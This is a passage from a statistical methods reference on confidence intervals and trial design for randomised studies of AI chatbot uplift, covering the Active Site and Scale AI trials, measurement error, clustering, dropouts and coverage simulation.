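A causal bootstrap on the 128 good attenders would shuffle the same 128 people between the arms in every redraw, so it would not account for how a different assignment could have changed who attended. The full comparison does not have this problem, and Hong and colleagues rightly made it their main analysis. They report that excluding the four people in the control arm who admitted using AI did not change their conclusions. That check is reassuring, but it also selects people by what they did after assignment.

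The protocol's definition could also have introduced bias, because it would have admitted anyone who succeeded at all five tasks, however few sessions they attended. Someone who attended too few sessions could therefore qualify only by succeeding at every task. The clause seems to have made no difference in this trial, because all 128 people met the attendance rule, but other researchers should not copy it.

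### Errors in recorded use

The comparison between users and non-users would be unreliable even if participants had chosen at random whether to use the model, because the records contain errors. Suppose that use is unrelated to ability and that the model helps, so that 50% of 60 users succeed and 30% of 40 non-users do. If the log misses 20 of the users, regardless of how well they did, they are counted as non-users. The success rate among recorded non-users rises to 37%, and the apparent benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13.

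Errors in recorded use that depend on the outcome can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a trial has 60 users and 40 non-users, and 30% of each group succeed, so 18 users and 12 non-users succeed. Half of the 42 users who failed leave before an exit survey about use, and an analyst counts those 21 people as non-users. The recorded success rate is then 18 in 39, or 46%, for users and 12 in 61, or 20%, for non-users. The 26-point gap comes entirely from the missing surveys. Neither kind of bootstrap would remove it, because both would resample the incorrect records.

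In the Active Site trial, errors in recorded use are a particular concern for images. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the number of images people uploaded and success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). But their count leaves out images sent to Claude, so a person who relied on Claude for image analysis could appear among the lightest users. If these omissions were unrelated to success, they would tend to hide any real association.

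Estimates of the effect of access avoid these errors because they can be calculated without a record of use. When some users in the access arm go unrecorded, the measured difference in uptake is too small, which makes the ratio estimate of the effect of use too large.

### Randomising encouragement, training or limits

Researchers who want to measure the effect of using the model can randomise something that changes participants' use of it. The analyst can then redraw that random assignment and apply the methods for the effect of access, using this assignment in place of the assignment of access.

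A trial can give everyone access to the model and randomly encourage half of them to use it, for example with daily reminders and help getting started. Suppose encouragement raises the share of users from 60% to 85%, and use adds 20 percentage points to a person's chance of success. The encouraged group's success rate would then be 0.25 × 20 = 5 points higher. Dividing 5 by 0.25 recovers the 20 points, provided that encouragement affects success only through use. That condition would fail if, for example, the reminders also improved attendance.

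The compliers in this design are the people who use the model only because of the encouragement. The design would also need about 1,500 people in each group, by the earlier calculation for a 5-point difference. That makes encouragement practical for short online tasks but probably not for an eight-week laboratory study.

Randomising training would help distinguish a weak model from users who do not know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies could provide stronger and more frequent training. Their trial cannot measure the effect of training, because both arms took the same course. A new trial could randomly assign both access and extra training, creating four groups. The analyst would then compare the effect of access with and without the extra training. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the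 same size.

Randomly limiting use would give the most direct evidence about how the amount of use affects success. In the invented trial from earlier, the 12-point effect of access could come entirely from each user's first 10 prompts, or equally from every prompt. To test this, researchers could set a limit of 10 prompts for a randomly chosen half of the people with access. If only the first 10 prompts matter, the limit would make no difference. If every prompt helps equally, the limit would lower the success rate by 27 points among the 30% of people who send 50 prompts, and by 8 points across the whole limited group. With success rates of 34% without the limit and 26% with it, about 510 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated for this reference).

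The result would be the effect of a prompt limit, which a company considering one needs to know. It would differ slightly from the effect of sending fewer prompts, because people who know they have only 10 may write longer, more careful ones. Researchers should therefore keep the full transcripts as well as the prompt counts.

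## Checking the interval against dropouts, shared conditions and repeated tasks

The interval methods described so far treat each participant as one unit with one complete outcome, unaffected by anyone else in the trial. But people drop out, share rooms and do several tasks each, and companies release new models partway through. An analyst can handle some of these problems by changing what the program redraws or resamples. Others can't be detected in the data from a single trial, so researchers have to design the trial to prevent them.

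### Redrawing within sessions

Hong and colleagues randomised separately within the morning and afternoon sessions so that each had enough workstations, but this also affects the interval. If half of each session goes to each arm, no draw can put most of the morning participants in the same arm, so the bootstrap's redraws should also split each session in half.

Suppose 60% of the 100 people in a morning session succeed, as do 20% of the 100 in an afternoon session, and access to the model changes nobody's result. Redrawing within sessions gives the estimate a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Shuffling all 200 people together gives 6.9 points, which makes the interval 9% too wide (calculated for this reference). To avoid this, the analyst pairs and redraws people within each session, then averages the two sessions' differences, weighted by session size.

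The best way to redraw the assignments is to rerun the program that made the original ones. Active Site has published its program, so an analyst can run it again with different seeds. The original seeds came from a US government service that broadcasts random numbers. *Causal Bootstrap for General Randomized Designs* (Brennan, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that draws every new assignment from the trial's own procedure. The procedure must be known and must give everyone some chance of being in either arm.

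### Several tasks per person

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on others. Suppose each person does m tasks, each answer has variance s², and any two answers from the same person have correlation r. The variance of that person's average score is then

variance = (s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

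Treating all the answers as independent understates the variance by the factor in square brackets. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error is then only about half the correct size, and the 95% interval covers the true value only about 69% of the time (calculated for this reference).

The remedy is to resample people instead of answers. In the ordinary bootstrap, the program includes all of a person's answers each time it draws that person. In the causal bootstrap, it uses each person's average score as their outcome and moves whole people between arms. Setting more tasks does little to narrow the interval. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, ten of them give as much information as 2.7 independent answers, and a hundred give only as much as 3.3, so researchers would do better to recruit more people.

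Active Site's main analysis avoids the problem because each person has a single result, but its Bayesian model of all five tasks needs a term for each participant's skill. Hong and colleagues found that versions of the model with that term predicted results left out of the fit much better than versions without it, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

If researchers randomise tasks within each person, as METR did with software developers, the program should redraw the condition of each task and keep each task with the person who did it. Differences in general ability largely cancel out in this design, but the effect of access may still differ between people, which matters if the analyst wants to generalise to people outside the trial.

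Ten people supplied most of the answers in the Scale AI study, so variation between people can matter a lot. Suppose each of them does 39 tasks, half with AI, and accuracy is 17% with it and 5% without. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. If the effect of access also varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error for people in general rises to 4.0 points (calculated for this reference). Even resampling people would give too narrow an interval here, because ten people are too few to show how much people differ.

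*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes analyzing participants' written responses with models that have separate terms for each participant and each question. When those models failed to fit, the researchers used regressions with standard errors that allow for correlation among one person's answers. Question terms matter because the study assigned most written questions to only two people each, so one condition could have received easier questions by chance. The paper doesn't name the model behind its main odds ratio of 4.16, and says only that the accuracy figures adjust for variability, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio's confidence interval allows for repeated answers in the same way.

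### Conditions that a whole arm shares

Active Site's two arms worked in separate rooms. This made it harder for people with chatbots to pass on advice to the control arm, but it also meant that a difference between the rooms, such as faulty equipment in one of them, could look like an effect of chatbot access.

Resampling participants cannot measure this kind of variation, because every record from the access arm already includes that room's influence and there is no second room with chatbots for comparison. An internet outage that hits only the access arm causes the same problem, as does a useful tip that spreads through one arm. The Neyman variance also misses these shared effects, since it accounts only for chance variation that is independent between participants.

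Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm and a standard error of 6.3 points, and that shared conditions typically shift each arm's success rate up or down by 4 points. The true standard deviation of the estimate is √(6.3² + 4² + 4²) = 8.5 points, so the 95% interval contains the true effect 86% of the time. Recruiting more people makes this coverage worse, because the interval narrows but the shared shifts do not shrink. With 1,000 people in each arm, coverage falls to 49% (calculated for this reference).

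The solution is to use several rooms per arm, assign whole rooms at random, and redraw the rooms. Six rooms are too few. There are only 20 ways to pick three of them, so a two-sided randomisation test cannot give a P value below 10%. Eight rooms give 70 possible assignments and a minimum P value of 2.9%. With only two rooms, the arms could swap places every week if participants can move their work.

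Active Site's staff did prevent one shared problem by mixing samples from both arms before assessing them, so a bad day of measurements would have affected both arms alike.

A tip also creates a more serious problem than a faulty machine does, because it makes one person's result depend on who else is in the arm, so Y(1) no longer has a single value for each person. Brennan and colleagues exclude such cases from their method. If tips stay within rooms, redrawing whole rooms still works, because the effects of the tips stay with the room. If tips pass from the access arm to the control arm, they usually make the effect look smaller, and no interval corrects for that. People in separate rooms can still talk on the way home, so researchers should ask participants at the end of the trial what they learned from one another.

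### A model that changes during the trial

People in Active Site's access arm received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. Since everyone with access received each model on the same day, the data cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effect of six or seven weeks of practice. The trial estimates the effect of access to what three companies offered that summer, in the order they released it.

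The new models probably made little difference to the cell culture task. Hong and colleagues estimate that half of the access arm had succeeded by day 31, at least a week before GPT-5 arrived. The control arm took 45 days to reach the same point. The new models had more opportunity to affect the later tasks, one of which participants could not start until session 23.

An analyst can remove the effect of the new models by counting only successes before 7 August. The comparison stays fair because the cut-off date is the same for everyone, regardless of arm. The interval is then for the effect of access to the June models over a shorter period. The program can redraw the assignment as usual, using whether each person succeeded before that date as the outcome. For the core sequence, this would leave even fewer successes to analyse.

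Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through data collection in the Scale AI study. The researchers report that 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant effect on results. This is weak evidence that the change didn't matter, because so few participants used the model and those who did had chosen to. Participants also had access to several models at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and participants used Gemini Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. The study treats all the models as a single condition, so its result applies to the whole set and not to any one model.

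Researchers who want to study one model need to keep the same version throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues list fixed model snapshots among the solutions that practitioners proposed. To measure how much a new model helps, researchers can give it to a random half of the access arm when it comes out.

### Participants who leave

Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions, 13 with access and 12 without, as not completing the trial. Two of them in each arm had succeeded at cell culture, and they still count as successes on that task. In practice, anyone without a recorded success counts as a failure, whatever the reason.

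Under this rule nobody's outcome is missing, so the interval methods need no change. The trial then estimates the effect of access on success within eight weeks among people who are free to give up. That is a sensible effect to estimate when deciding whether to release a model, since a person who abandons a project has not completed it. The rule fits less well when a participant leaves for a new job, because a determined attacker might have continued.

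A different question is what would have happened if everyone had stayed. The later results of the people who left are missing, so without further assumptions the analyst can only calculate the extremes. The table gives these for both outcomes as differences in percentage points, with 95% Neyman intervals calculated for this reference. In the group of 25, the result of everyone without a recorded success is treated as unknown.

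| Assumption about the unknown results | Cell culture | Core sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.9) | −1.4 (−8.9 to 6.1) |
| All would have succeeded | 14.7 (1.2 to 28.2) | −0.3 (−13.6 to 13.0) |
| Only those with access would have succeeded | 27.9 (13.8 to 41.9) | 15.5 (4.6 to 26.4) |
| Only those without access would have succeeded | 0.4 (−14.4 to 15.2) | −17.2 (−27.8 to −6.5) |

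An interval that allows for every assumption runs from the lowest limit to the highest. For cell culture, it runs from −14.4 to 41.9 points, nearly twice as wide as the original. For the core sequence, it runs from −27.8 to 26.4 points, more than three times as wide.

These extremes are far-fetched for the core sequence, because only 9 of the 128 regular attendees completed it. They also don't account for how much of the trial the other 25 people attended. The published averages imply that these 25 came to roughly 24 to 30 of the 39 sessions (calculated for this reference), so many of them had plenty of time to succeed.

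A more informative check is to find the smallest number of changed results that would alter the conclusion. For cell culture, the interval would exclude zero if two of the 11 people with unknown results in the access arm had succeeded and none of the 10 in the control arm had. The result is therefore sensitive to small differences in who left and why.

Hong and colleagues handle dropouts differently in their analysis of time to success. They count people only until they leave, and assume that those people would otherwise have gone on succeeding at the same rate as those who stayed. Under this assumption, people with access spent an average of six fewer days without success at cell culture (95% interval 1 to 11 days). This interval excludes zero, while the interval for the main comparison of success rates includes it, but the two intervals concern different outcomes and rest on different assumptions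 about the people who left.

### A coverage simulation before the trial

Researchers can test how well each interval method would work in their trial before recruiting anyone. They invent participants with known potential outcomes, simulate the trial many times, and record each method's coverage.

1. Give each simulated person a chance of using the model in each arm, and a chance of success with and without using it. Someone might have a 70% chance of using the model if given access and no chance otherwise, with a 45% chance of success when using it and 25% when not. The expected effect of access on that person is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points.
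2. Draw a random shift for each arm or room and add it to the chance of success of everyone there.
3. Draw each person's use and outcome for both arms.
4. Assign people to arms with the program that the real trial will use, and hide the outcomes that nobody would observe.
5. Let some people drop out, and apply the trial's rule for counting them.
6. Compute an interval by every method under consideration.
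7. Record the width of each interval, whether the method failed to produce one, and whether it contains the average effect in that run and the average expected effect. For intervals for the effect of use, record whether they contain the true effect among compliers.
8. Repeat from step 2 at least 2,000 times.

With 2,000 repeats, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about half a point. With 10,000, it is about 0.2 points.

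In step 3, the programmer must decide how a person's luck in one arm relates to their luck in the other. If the program uses the same random number for both arms, anyone who would succeed without the model also succeeds with it, as long as the model never lowers a person's chance of success. If it uses separate random numbers, some people who would succeed without the model fail with it. This choice changes the coverage of the average effect in one run, but not the coverage of the average expected effect.

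The next table suggests settings to vary.

| Setting | Values to try | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake with access | 95%, 60%, 15% | Whether intervals for the effect of use become unbounded |
| Success without access | 55%, 20%, 5% | How the methods cope with rare successes |
| Use of the model | Same in every repeat, or partly up to chance | Whether the causal variance is too small |
| Typical shift shared by an arm | 0, 2 or 4 points | How much it matters to have one room per arm |
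| Dropouts | None, 16% equally in both arms, 16% mostly in one arm | Whether the counting rule distorts the result |

The simulation should include success rates well below what researchers expect. Active Site's control arm completed the core sequence about a third as often as the planners had assumed, and about half as often as experts and experienced forecasters had predicted in a survey. A simulation limited to the expected rates would not have shown the poor coverage that causal intervals can have with so few successes.

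The programmer should first check the code against cases with known answers. In the earlier example where all the variation in the access arm is luck, the causal variance should give coverage of about 83%. With shared shifts of 4 points and 100 people per arm, the Neyman interval should give about 86%.

Brennan and colleagues also suggest A/A tests, which compare two groups that receive the same treatment. An analyst with records from a pilot can randomly split the control arm into two pretend arms thousands of times and compute an interval for each split. The true difference is zero, so about 95% of the intervals should contain zero. This test uses real outcomes instead of invented ones, but it cannot show how the intervals perform when the effect of access varies between people.

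Researchers can then choose the narrowest interval that keeps its coverage in every plausible setting without shared shifts, and name it in the protocol. None of the methods will keep its coverage when shared shifts are large. If the simulation shows that plausible shifts would matter, the researchers need more rooms, because changing the formula won't fix the problem.

### What to report

In their guidelines of May 2026, Kelly and colleagues set out 33 recommendations for trials that measure the effect of AI on people. Kelly and colleagues intend them both for planning a trial and for judging a finished one. Several bear directly on the interval. Authors should report:

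- the effect in its original units, with a 95% confidence interval and an exact P value
- the software, random seed and ratio they used to assign participants, and who carried out the assignment
- how much participants actually used AI, with the effect of access as the main result and the effect among compliers as a check
- correlations within groups, if they assigned groups instead of individuals
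- a diagram of how many people joined, left and entered the analysis, with dropouts counted separately for each arm
- how the results change under different treatments of missing data, and when the AI system changed during the study.

Kelly and colleagues add that a study's stated uncertainty should allow for clustering, repeated measurements and, where relevant, participants' influence on one another. They also recommend a P value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Meeting that threshold requires a 99.5% interval that excludes zero, not just a 95% interval. The 99.5% interval is 43% wider, and a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect (calculated for this reference).

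Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. None of the 33 guidelines requires authors to state whether their interval allows for a different assignment, different participants or different luck with the model. A paper could therefore follow them all and still leave readers unsure what would vary between the hypothetical repeated trials that define its 95% confidence level.
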